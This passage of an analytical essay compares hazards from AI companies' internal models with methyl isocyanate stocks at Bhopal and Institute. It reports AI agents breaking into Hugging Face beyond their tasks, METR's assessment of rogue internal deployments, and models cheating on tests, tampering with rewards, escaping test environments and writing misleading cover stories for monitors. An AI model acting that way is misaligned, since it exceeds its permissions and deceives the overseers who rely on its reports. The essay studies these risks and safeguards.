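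People, rather than agents, caused one earlier incident. In April, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum had got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. An unnamed source said the group had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. The incident suggests that restricting a model to selected partners can fail within hours, although the group did not steal the weights.

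METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total includes incidents in which agents faked results or acted against their users' wishes, so it covers much more than harm to outsiders.

### METR's assessment of internal agents

METR had tried to measure the danger from agents inside AI companies before any of these test incidents became public. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. As it had advised the year before, METR assessed the companies rather than individual products and did not tie the assessment to any release.

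Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also gave METR confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and David Rein's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

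METR assessed whether agents could start a rogue deployment and how hard it would be to stop. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, as Delaney and colleagues do for insiders. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust, meaning able to survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR gave no probability for this conclusion. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

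METR is unusually frank about the weaknesses of the exercise. A company could withdraw without anyone outside knowing, at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise confidential facts, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided comparing the companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not central to the assessment. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its judgment. One reader commented that this need is greater than the companies' need for the evaluation.

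These limits make the report's reassuring findings weaker than its worrying ones, because a company had reasons to hold back bad news but little reason to exaggerate the danger from its own agents. The February to March assessment also cannot show how robust a rogue deployment of the summer's models would have been. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The Hugging Face incident gives a partial answer. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, so this was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but OpenAI did not know what they were doing. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers and on the limited budgets of their test runs. By the morning of 12 July many of those runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified, and the attack soon lost momentum. This fits METR's finding that agents could act without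 permission but could not keep such activity going for long. But hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening, so the companies had less opportunity to stop such a group than they might have hoped.

### Artificial conditions or missing protections

The Hugging Face incident can be seen as a laboratory accident with limited consequences. It damaged data and computer systems, whereas the MIC at Bhopal killed thousands of people. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 agent actions and argues that they "do not make a rogue AI". He wants readers to distinguish what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and turned off its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*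 (2026) adds that some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI calls the combination rare and unexpected.

The artificial conditions are a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an agent that books meetings. They are a much weaker reason to stop worrying about unreleased models, because companies create such conditions when developing them. A developer has to test hacking ability with the filters off, and to run a model for a long time to find out what it can do. Broken tasks are also hard to avoid, as OpenAI says of its own very large training runs. Nor does the behaviour require a hacking test, since the first attempts to get online came from an agent that had a spreadsheet to fill in.

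The more serious interpretation is that the agents lacked protections that a product would have had. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack outside its task when run with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. If the same applied to the attack on Hugging Face, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700. Seven might not have been enough for a campaign that relied on pooling discoveries, though a single agent found the first logins. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company produced both figures after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

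The main safety equipment at Bhopal was also out of service on the night of the leak. OpenAI had a better reason for leaving its protections off, since some of them would have interfered with the measurement. But that reason applies more to the filters than to the monitors, which OpenAI could have run without affecting the test.

Some researchers doubt that restoring the protections would be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had come to share the concern by November.

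The agents had credentials for a company whose files many other developers download, and had shown that they could edit some of its private code. An attacker who wanted to spread malicious software could have done far more damage with that access, but the agents used it to look for clues about a test. Their narrow aim limited the damage more than OpenAI's security did, and a company cannot rely on the next model's aim being as harmless.

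## Whether the hazard grows without customers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't working for a customer, and OpenAI would probably have run the same tests with half as many ChatGPT users. To that extent, the danger inside AI companies can grow even if few people use AI. But somebody has to pay for the computing, and companies build these models partly because they expect to sell them or their successors. Similarly, Union Carbide made MIC only because farmers bought pesticides, though farmers never handled MIC itself.

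### Production and stock at Institute

In a plant that runs steadily, inventory is the rate of production multiplied by the residence time, and the Institute plant made about 50 tonnes of MIC a day at its busiest. At that rate,

40 tonnes ÷ 50 tonnes per day = 0.8 days, or about 19 hours.

Institute could therefore make about as much MIC as Bhopal's tank 610 held in less than a day. If the next step had consumed all of it within ten minutes, the plant would have held only

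50 tonnes per day × (10 ÷ 1,440) days ≈ 0.35 tonnes.

Farmers would have received just as much pesticide, from a stock less than a hundredth the size of the one at Bhopal.

Demand still matters, because it sets the rate of production. The National Research Council reports that the most MIC the Institute plant ever stored was 1 million pounds, about eleven times the contents of tank 610. In the late 1970s the plant was making more than 40 million pounds a year. By 2008 it made around 10 million and stored at most 200,000. In days of output, those stocks were

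1,000,000 ÷ 40,000,000 × 365 ≈ 9 days

200,000 ÷ 10,000,000 × 365 ≈ 7 days.

Output at Institute had fallen by three quarters and the maximum stock by four fifths. The hazard there shrank roughly in step with the business, which is good evidence that the danger of an intermediate is related to customer demand.

The plant needed several days' stock because farmers buy pesticides in seasons. The MIC unit ran for most of the year, with one long shutdown in July and August. Two of the pesticide units needed MIC all year, but the others, including the one for carbaryl, needed it for only four or five months. Even in season, the carbaryl reactor ran for 12 days and then stopped for three while operators dissolved the solids that had built up inside. Operators could vary the output of MIC by a factor of about three, and they relied on the storage tanks to cover the remaining mismatch. Over short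 periods, the more useful equation is

change in stock = MIC produced − MIC consumed.

If the MIC unit had kept running at its average 2008 rate for three days while no other unit took any MIC, the stock would have grown by 37 tonnes. That is an upper limit, since other units usually did take some. But a fall in demand can still increase the stock for a while if production is slower to respond.

### Bhopal's stock in 1984

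The market for the Bhopal plant's products was much smaller than Union Carbide had hoped when it built the plant. By 1984 the plant was making Sevin at about a quarter of its capacity, according to Broughton's history of the disaster. Crop failures and debt had left Indian farmers with less money for pesticides, and in July the company told local managers to close the plant and prepare it for sale.

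The plant stopped making MIC on 23 October. Forty days later, tank 610 still held 41 tonnes. One molecule of MIC makes one molecule of carbaryl, and their molar masses are 57 and 201 grams per mole, so 40 tonnes of MIC would make

40 × 201 ÷ 57 ≈ 140 tonnes of carbaryl.

With few buyers, the company had little reason to turn its stored MIC into carbaryl quickly. Once the leak gave it a reason, the plant converted the remaining MIC within three weeks.

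The second equation applies here, but the steady-state formula doesn't help, because the production rate was zero and the MIC could be stored indefinitely. The plant was neither making nor using MIC, so the stock did not change. Its size depended more on the sales Union Carbide had once expected than on its sales in 1984.

The hazard also depended on the condition of the stored MIC. Bloch and Jung's *Learning from Bhopal* traces how the plant came to store MIC without cooling it. A pump seal shattered in January 1982, and the resulting leak sent about 25 workers to hospital. Three days later the plant shut down the refrigeration system, which depended on such pumps. The temperature of the stored MIC then varied between about 15°C and 40°C. The high-temperature alarm was set at 11°C, so the plant disconnected it.

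On this account, the plant stopped refrigeration because of faulty seals, before the worst of the fall in sales. But the National Research Council also lists reduced staffing, high turnover and poor maintenance among the causes that investigators identified, and these are common at a plant that is losing money. Weak sales may therefore have made each stored tonne more dangerous, even though they gave the company less reason to make more.

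### What makes an internal model more dangerous

No single quantity measures the hazard of an AI model the way tonnes measure the hazard of MIC. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the hazard of a model in internal use depends mostly on how capable it is, how many copies are running, what they have permission to reach, and how long they run, rather than on how many customers the model has.

These factors reinforce one another. As Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power implies, even a very capable agent can do little harm if it can reach nothing important. The number of copies and the time in use matter because they turn rare behaviour into likely behaviour. If an agent does something seriously harmful in a fraction p of its sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one such event in N sessions is

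1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a behaviour has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of it occurring at least once is about 1% after 100 sessions and 63% after 10,000. A small team that tests a model for a day could easily miss behaviour that becomes probable once the whole company uses the model. The Hugging Face agents were not independent, which made matters worse.

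The inventory formula itself carries over to running agents. Operations researchers call it Little's law, and it holds for anything that arrives, stays for a while and leaves:

agents running at once = agents started per hour × hours each one runs.

As models become able to do longer tasks, the number of agents running inside a company can grow a hundredfold without any new users. If staff start 1,000 agents an hour and each finishes in six minutes, about 100 are running at any moment. If staff start them at the same rate but each works for ten hours, about 10,000 are running.

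The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short studies by Epoch AI, a group that tracks computing in AI. Much of the agent capacity serves customers, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many agents AI companies run for themselves.

### Internal use in 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about its own use of AI. Rolfes (2026) reports in *Anthropic*, a note for investors from the data company PitchBook, that more than 80% of the company's production code came through Claude by June 2026. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% that month, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's September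 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.

Agents can write a great deal of code that adds little, so 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much progress. The 26% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Still, Anthropic takes the trend seriously enough to warn investors. In November it told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would bring additional safety rules into force (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

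Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a very different account in October. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code too, but the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

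If DeepMind's October report is right, it weakens Apollo's scenario of runaway progress, which requires research to accelerate. The report has much less bearing on the danger from agents themselves, because an agent that writes production code may be able to damage the company's systems even if it doesn't speed up research.

Spending on computing is a better measure of internal use than lines of code, and research takes a large share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between serving some one billion users and research and development, which includes training. Research had a larger share in 2024, but the amount of computing it received still grew, because half of OpenAI's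 capacity at the end of 2025 was more than twice its entire capacity a year earlier.

Most of that research computing does not go directly into a product. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Many experiments involve small models that could hardly hurt anyone, so these figures do not mean that nine tenths of the danger lies outside the released models.

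Anthropic spends more on computing for research than on running models for customers. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts its 2025 computing costs at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for customers, a split of about 60 to 40. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, most of the company's $8.9 billion in computing spending went to research and less than a third to customers. Research computing therefore cost more than $4.4 billion in those six months, which exceeds the total for all of 2025.

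### Who pays for the training

The main objection to treating the hazard as independent of adoption is that all this growth happened while AI was selling very well. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion. Epoch AI credits growth in revenue and funding with allowing Anthropic and OpenAI to expand their computing faster than the world as a whole.

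Investors have covered much of the cost. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reported accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, so customers paid for less than two fifths of what OpenAI spent. Investors presumably supplied the rest because they thought many more people and firms would pay later. If everyone came to believe that AI would never sell, it is hard to see who would finance the next generation of models at this scale.

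The objection is strong, and it fits the history of MIC. Without a market for carbamates, there would have been no tank 610. But it shows only that the hazard depends on money, which doesn't have to come from selling AI. Google and Meta, for instance, can pay for their AI laboratories out of advertising, and both own huge numbers of chips. Their internal models could become more dangerous even if few people used their chatbots.

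A company may also want a powerful model mainly for its own use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's first public filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan. He reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement of this kind. Under that plan, customers help pay for the models, but the models do their most important work inside the company. MIC had no comparable use, because it could not help design a better chemical plant.

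### If sales halved

If Anthropic lost half its sales overnight, its existing models would be just as capable the next morning. The first change would be in how the company used its chips.

Customers could leave much faster than Anthropic could cancel its computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can cut their use with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing regardless of demand. Its commitments of all kinds totaled about $895 billion in November, of which $214 billion is conditional or terminable, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop its agreements with SpaceX first, since either side can end them on 90 days' notice. The earliest this could take effect is April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May for the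 other.

Anthropic would therefore have idle chips for some months. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, so researchers and customers were competing for the same machines. A slump would end that competition. If serving customers takes a third of the computing, halving their use would free a sixth. Moving all of that to research would raise research computing from four sixths of the total to five sixths, an increase of 25%, which staff could use to run more agents.

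Anthropic might instead save money. In the third quarter it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $5 billion on short-term computing contracts. If it gave up all of those contracts, about half of the total, and customers still used a sixth of the original capacity, a third would remain for research, half as much as before. The actual drop would be somewhat smaller, because short-term computing costs more and so makes up less than half of the capacity. Halved sales could therefore increase internal computing by a quarter or cut it nearly in half, depending on what management chose.

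Anthropic would not have to choose the cuts immediately. Half of its third-quarter revenue comes to about $34 billion over a year. Its commitments for the year to September 2027 require payments of $69.8 billion. Other costs, at the third-quarter rate and leaving out a $2 billion charge that involved no cash, would add about $23 billion. The shortfall would be

69.8 + 23 − 34 ≈ $59 billion.

Mowshowitz puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, enough to cover more than two such years, and Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq. The estimate is crude because it assumes that the bills stay level, but Anthropic has committed to larger ones later. Some suppliers might also demand earlier payment from a customer in trouble. Anthropic warned investors that it must increase its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Still, the company could continue training new models for a year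 or two even after a severe fall in sales.

A company losing customers might give its AI agents wider permissions so that they can do the work of people it has dismissed, or cut the staff who supervise them. It might also rush out a doubtful model to win customers back. Good managers could avoid this, but the Bhopal plant lacked staff and maintenance, which is a reason not to assume that a shrinking business is safer.

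A long slump in sales would probably reduce the hazard, because investors would withdraw and the next model would be smaller or later than planned. This would take years rather than months. Some danger would remain regardless of sales, because the models a company has already trained stay usable until somebody deletes them.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

AI companies now face a version of this question by choice. In an Axios article of 24 November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many staff at the two companies doubted their strongest models could be released safely. People inside and outside the companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees think the safety problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

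Mills's sources describe these models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They give two reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them, which can include getting around safety measures. Second, models show less of their reasoning as they improve, and some of the most advanced internal ones have written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than their makers would be able to trick them.

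Both faults would remain if the company never released the model, so they are at least as much a reason to worry about internal use as about release. Anthropic accepted this in its reply to Axios. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. METR had made a similar argument in January 2025. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, which addresses the danger to customers more directly than the danger from internal agents.

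Withholding a model reduces some risks. Customers can't use it for cybercrime or give it access to thousands of other companies' systems, and rivals can't train their own models on its answers. Withholding it also gives software companies and hospitals a little time to prepare. Epoch AI found that the best openly available models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. If an internal model is three months ahead of anything on sale, openly available models might match it in about seven months. The delay could be longer for a model whose answers nobody outside the company can study.

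The other three dangers (theft, misuse by insiders, and agents acting on their own) remain, and could grow if the company keeps training. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every three months and releases each one after six. By the inventory formula, 4 models a year × 0.5 years = 2 models are waiting for release at any time. If the company stops releasing models but continues to train them, eight will be waiting after a year and a half. The newest will then be two years ahead of the last one released, instead of six months, so outsiders will have no comparable model for their own defence and little idea of what an attacker with a stolen copy could do. This gap is more serious than the increase in the number of stored models, since the older ones may add little danger.

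Unlike a build-up of MIC, withholding a model does not by itself add to what the company stores, because selling a model doesn't remove it from the company's servers. Withholding does lengthen the time during which the company's staff, its agents or thieves can have something nobody else has. The danger during that time depends on what the company does with the model. OpenAI encrypted and locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, which left little risk other than theft. A company that kept a similar model in daily use, with access to its training systems, would reduce the risk from customers but increase the risk from its own agents.

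An internal-only policy would not free companies from the need for customers either. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most powerful AI inside the leading companies and give the public access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. In mathematics, for example, an Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone can study the proof without the model.

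Under such a policy, an unreleased model would be in much the same commercial position as MIC, because customers would pay for what the company made with it but never receive the model. Strong sales of those products would give the company a reason to run more copies of the model for longer, so the internal hazard could grow with demand. Some of the employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and the policy would not remove that temptation.

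Only slower training would limit how far ahead the internal models get. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Such a delay postpones production of a new model, much as the Bhopal plant stopped producing MIC when it shut down the unit in October 1984, but the company still has its existing models.

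## Whether the dangerous step can be avoided or kept small

Chemical engineers have long looked for ways to reduce or eliminate the hazard in making a product without resorting to stopping production. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, gave them the slogan "What you don't have, can't leak" in a 1977 lecture, three years after an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people.

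Kletz's idea became inherently safer design, which the National Research Council divides into four strategies. A company can substitute a less hazardous material or reaction, for example by replacing a flammable solvent with water. It can minimise the amount of hazardous material it keeps. It can moderate the conditions by diluting a chemical, chilling it or building the plant far from houses. It can also simplify the plant so operators have fewer chances to make a mistake.

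Other protections leave the hazard in place and try to control it. A wall around a tank does this, and so do sprinklers and staff training. Companies usually have several such layers, and on paper the combination looks extremely reliable. If each of three layers fails once in 10,000 times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

(1 ÷ 10,000)³ = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000.

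The failures at Bhopal were not independent, because the same struggling plant was responsible for maintaining all the safety equipment. If the plant had kept no MIC in its tanks, it would not have needed any of that equipment.

### Carbaryl with and without MIC

The Institute plant made carbaryl for years without using MIC. From 1961 to 1977, according to the National Research Council, it combined 1-naphthol with phosgene to make a compound called a chloroformate, and then added methylamine:

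C₁₀H₇OH (1-naphthol) + COCl₂ (phosgene) → C₁₀H₇OCOCl (chloroformate) + HCl

C₁₀H₇OCOCl + CH₃NH₂ (methylamine) → C₁₀H₇OCONHCH₃ (carbaryl) + HCl

The route that avoids MIC uses the same ingredients as the MIC route, and both give off two molecules of hydrogen chloride for each molecule of carbaryl. The routes differ only in the order in which the ingredients react. MIC forms if phosgene reacts with methylamine first, but not if it reacts with 1-naphthol first.

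Union Carbide changed to the MIC route in 1978. The chloroformate process was highly corrosive, left a lot of waste and had a lower yield. With the change, the share of 1-naphthol that became carbaryl rose from 86% to 92%. A tonne of carbaryl takes at least 0.716 tonnes of 1-naphthol, so the plant needed

0.716 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.83 tonnes before the change

0.716 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.78 tonnes after it.

That saved only 6 or 7% of the 1-naphthol, but it cut the amount that failed to become carbaryl by almost half, from about 117 to 62 kilograms per tonne. The reduction mattered because the company was under pressure from new American clean air and water laws to pollute less.

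Going back to the older route would have removed the MIC but not the phosgene, which both routes need, and it would have brought back the corrosion and waste. In its study, the National Research Council accepts that the 1978 change went in the "wrong" direction if MIC is the only concern. It adds that the change may still have lowered the total risk of making carbaryl, depending on how much harm the pollution did and how likely a large leak was. In 1978 the pollution was happening every day, while a disaster like Bhopal was only a possibility. Carbaryl production became the plant's largest use of MIC, although carbaryl was the only carbamate made there in 2008 that had ever had an MIC-free route.

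### Making MIC only as it is needed

DuPont's 1985 process at LaPorte, which needs no MIC tank, replaced the MIC that the company had bought from Institute for its insecticide Lannate, after the Bhopal disaster led to restrictions on transporting the chemical. It starts from methylamine and carbon monoxide, with no phosgene. The first step gives N-methylformamide, which then reacts with oxygen at a very high temperature, with the help of palladium:

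CH₃NH₂ + CO → HCONHCH₃ (N-methylformamide)

2 HCONHCH₃ + O₂ → 2 CH₃NCO (MIC) + 2 H₂O

The second step produces both MIC and water, which would soon react. DuPont therefore had to turn the MIC into pesticide almost at once, so the process held only a few pounds of it at any moment. The company was on good terms with its neighbours in LaPorte and discussed the new process with them openly, and they accepted it.

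Bayer told the National Research Council that it knew of 29 ways to make MIC and had examined four of them more closely. Those four could have reduced the stock of MIC or removed the phosgene, but the plant would still have made MIC. They also produce MIC as a gas, whereas the pesticide units at Institute used it as a liquid.

| Process | Main ingredients | Obstacle at Institute |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Methylamine, carbon monoxide, oxygen | Less pure MIC, especially at start-up |
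| Cyanate | Sodium or potassium cyanate, dimethyl sulfate | About 1.5 kg of solid waste per kg of MIC, and a very large number of reactors |
| Diphenyl carbonate (Bayer's German plant, 1971 to 2002) | Diphenyl carbonate, dimethylurea | No ready American supply of dimethylurea |
| Enichem | Diphenyl carbonate, methylamine | Experience only at less than 5% of Institute's scale |

Purity affected safety as well as sales, because aldicarb granules made with impure MIC could give off more dust, which would expose farm workers to the poison. A process that protected people living near the factory could have shifted some of the danger to those workers.

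Keeping smaller stocks would also have meant stopping and restarting the plant's units more often, and accidents are most likely at those times. Between 1989 and 1991 Rhône-Poulenc, which then owned the plant, considered giving each of four pesticide lines its own small MIC unit, but it kept the single unit. With four units, any one leak would have been smaller, but a leak could have started in four places instead of one.

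When Bayer compared the routes again in 2010, only the existing process needed no new equipment, research or registration. Registration mattered a great deal because MIC made by a new process would contain different impurities. The EPA would have to approve the pesticides again, and farmers who went a season without them might not return to buying them. Carbamates were also near the end of their commercial life, which left little time for a new process to pay for itself.

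### The explosion at Institute in 2008

On 28 August 2008 a pressure vessel exploded in the plant's methomyl unit while operators were starting it up, and two employees died. A tank about 70 feet away held 6.8 tons of MIC. Staff filled it each night for the next day's work. The National Research Council reports that debris struck the steel shield around the tank, but the tank survived. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the vessel could have broken a vent pipe and released MIC if it had flown the other way. The board's chairman said the explosion was potentially "a serious near miss".

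A year later Bayer announced a $25 million project to cut its maximum stock of MIC from 200,000 pounds to 40,000 and to end storage above ground. It also closed the methomyl unit. The reduced stock of about 18 tonnes was still more than two fifths of what tank 610 held on the night of the Bhopal leak. Bayer had checked that the reduction was feasible, but it does not seem to have compared the risk of a larger stock with the risk of more frequent restarts.

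MIC production at Institute finally ended for other reasons. In August 2010 Bayer agreed with the EPA to withdraw aldicarb, and in January 2011 it announced that some of its carbamates no longer made economic sense, but it still wanted to produce MIC until the middle of 2012. Local residents sued in February, and a judge temporarily stopped the restart. A court-appointed engineering professor reported on 14 March that the risk from the MIC process was very low. Four days later Bayer abandoned the restart anyway, because it no longer expected to be ready for the 2011 growing season.

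The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that the plant's owners had tried to reduce the risk from MIC, mostly by adding protections to the existing process, but had never made a "systematic and complete" assessment of inherently safer processes. Bayer's comparison of processes left out how much MIC each would keep on site and how likely a leak into the community was. No process was best in every respect, however, so the study did not conclude that the owners had missed an obviously better one.

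The study also explains why a company may keep a more dangerous process than society would choose. Suppose an accident would cost the firm $50 million and has a 3% chance of happening in any year. The expected cost is

$50 million × 0.03 = $1.5 million a year.

A measure that halves the risk is then worth up to $750,000 a year to the firm. The calculation excludes the neighbours' losses unless a court or regulator makes the firm pay for them.

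### Filtering the training data

Changing a process is easiest before a company has chosen its technology, built the plant and made promises to customers. For an AI model, that point comes before pretraining, when the developer chooses the training text and can leave out material that would teach the model something dangerous. Leaving it out is the closest AI equivalent of making carbaryl without MIC.

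For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering out text relevant to biological threats from the training data for some of them. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that relied on safety training added afterwards, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

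The result is encouraging for unreleased models because this protection stays with the weights. A thief or rogue employee can get around a filter on the company's servers, but would have to teach the model what it never learned. The protection is incomplete, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The models tested were also small. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), about 400 times as many.

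Moonshot tried filtering at that scale in October 2026, before it published the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed data related to cybersecurity from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model then scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these precautions. Its predecessor had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtered model therefore kept

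(81 − 33) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.83,

or about five sixths of the improvement. It also failed twice as often as the unfiltered version, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. That may protect some targets, but an attacker who can choose among many of them loses little.

Maier infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, K3.1 Pro kept so much hacking skill partly because the filtering, unlike that in *Deep Ignorance*, came too late to affect what the base had learned in pretraining.

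The comparison also required an unfiltered version, so Moonshot had a more dangerous model inside the company than the one it gave the public. Ideally, filtering would prevent this. A developer can avoid it by building only the filtered version, but then it can't measure the filter's effect as directly.

Much of what makes a model dangerous is general ability that customers also want. Few customers need detailed knowledge of biological weapons, so a developer can remove much of it and still have a product to sell. But hacking depends on understanding what a program does and writing code that changes it, and programmers need the same skills to repair software. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would have to remove the ability to program, which is much of the reason to buy the model. Moonshot could not make its model bad at hacking, largely because it wanted to keep the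 model good at coding.

The persistence and teamwork that led to the Hugging Face intrusion also do not come from a particular set of documents, and both are useful in ordinary work.

### Repairing the training tasks

Developers can also change the tasks that a model practises on in reinforcement learning. Some of these tasks accidentally reward cheating, and others are impossible to complete honestly. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

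In April the company stopped all changes to its tasks for about a month. It rebuilt the system that runs them and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems, putting them back only after repairs. A later experiment suggests the work was worthwhile. Researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real tasks on which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

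The comparison is good evidence that bad tasks are one cause of dangerous behaviour, because it includes the same model before and after. Repairing them removes part of the hazard instead of guarding against it. But Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause, and it acknowledges that some flawed tasks still got through. In some cases its automatic monitors had correctly flagged a task and a human reviewer dismissed the warning. Despite this work, its production models also entered the systems of real organisations.

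Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable model will never be dangerous during training. DuPont's engineers could calculate how much MIC their process would contain before they built it, but AI developers mostly find out what a model will do by training it and then examining it. In August, OpenAI responded to this uncertainty by holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones and studied the results, much as a chemical company builds a pilot plant before a full-sized one. The method is sensible, but it will miss any behaviour that appears only in the larger run.

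### Deleting weights

Kletz's slogan applies literally to a prototype that a company no longer needs, because nobody can steal or run deleted weights. Deleting them costs almost nothing, but the company would have to pay for training again if it later wanted the model back, and it would lose the chance to study what went wrong.

The second loss can be serious. METR and Redwood's investigators could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, but as long as OpenAI keeps the weights, someone with better access may be able to repeat their analysis. If OpenAI had deleted the weights in July, only the transcripts would remain.

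In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases, rather than deleting them, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have interests. Under this policy, the number of models Anthropic must protect can only grow, though most of the old ones may add little danger.

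Old checkpoints can also make training safer. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training. Without a recent checkpoint, Anthropic would have lost much more than three days of training and might have been tempted to carry on with the faulty model.

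The Institute plant had a similar trade-off, because a smaller stock of MIC meant more restarts. For a model in training, a reasonable compromise is to keep a few recent checkpoints under strong security and delete the rest. Going back to an older checkpoint doesn't remove the newer one, so somebody has to delete it separately.

### Narrower permissions

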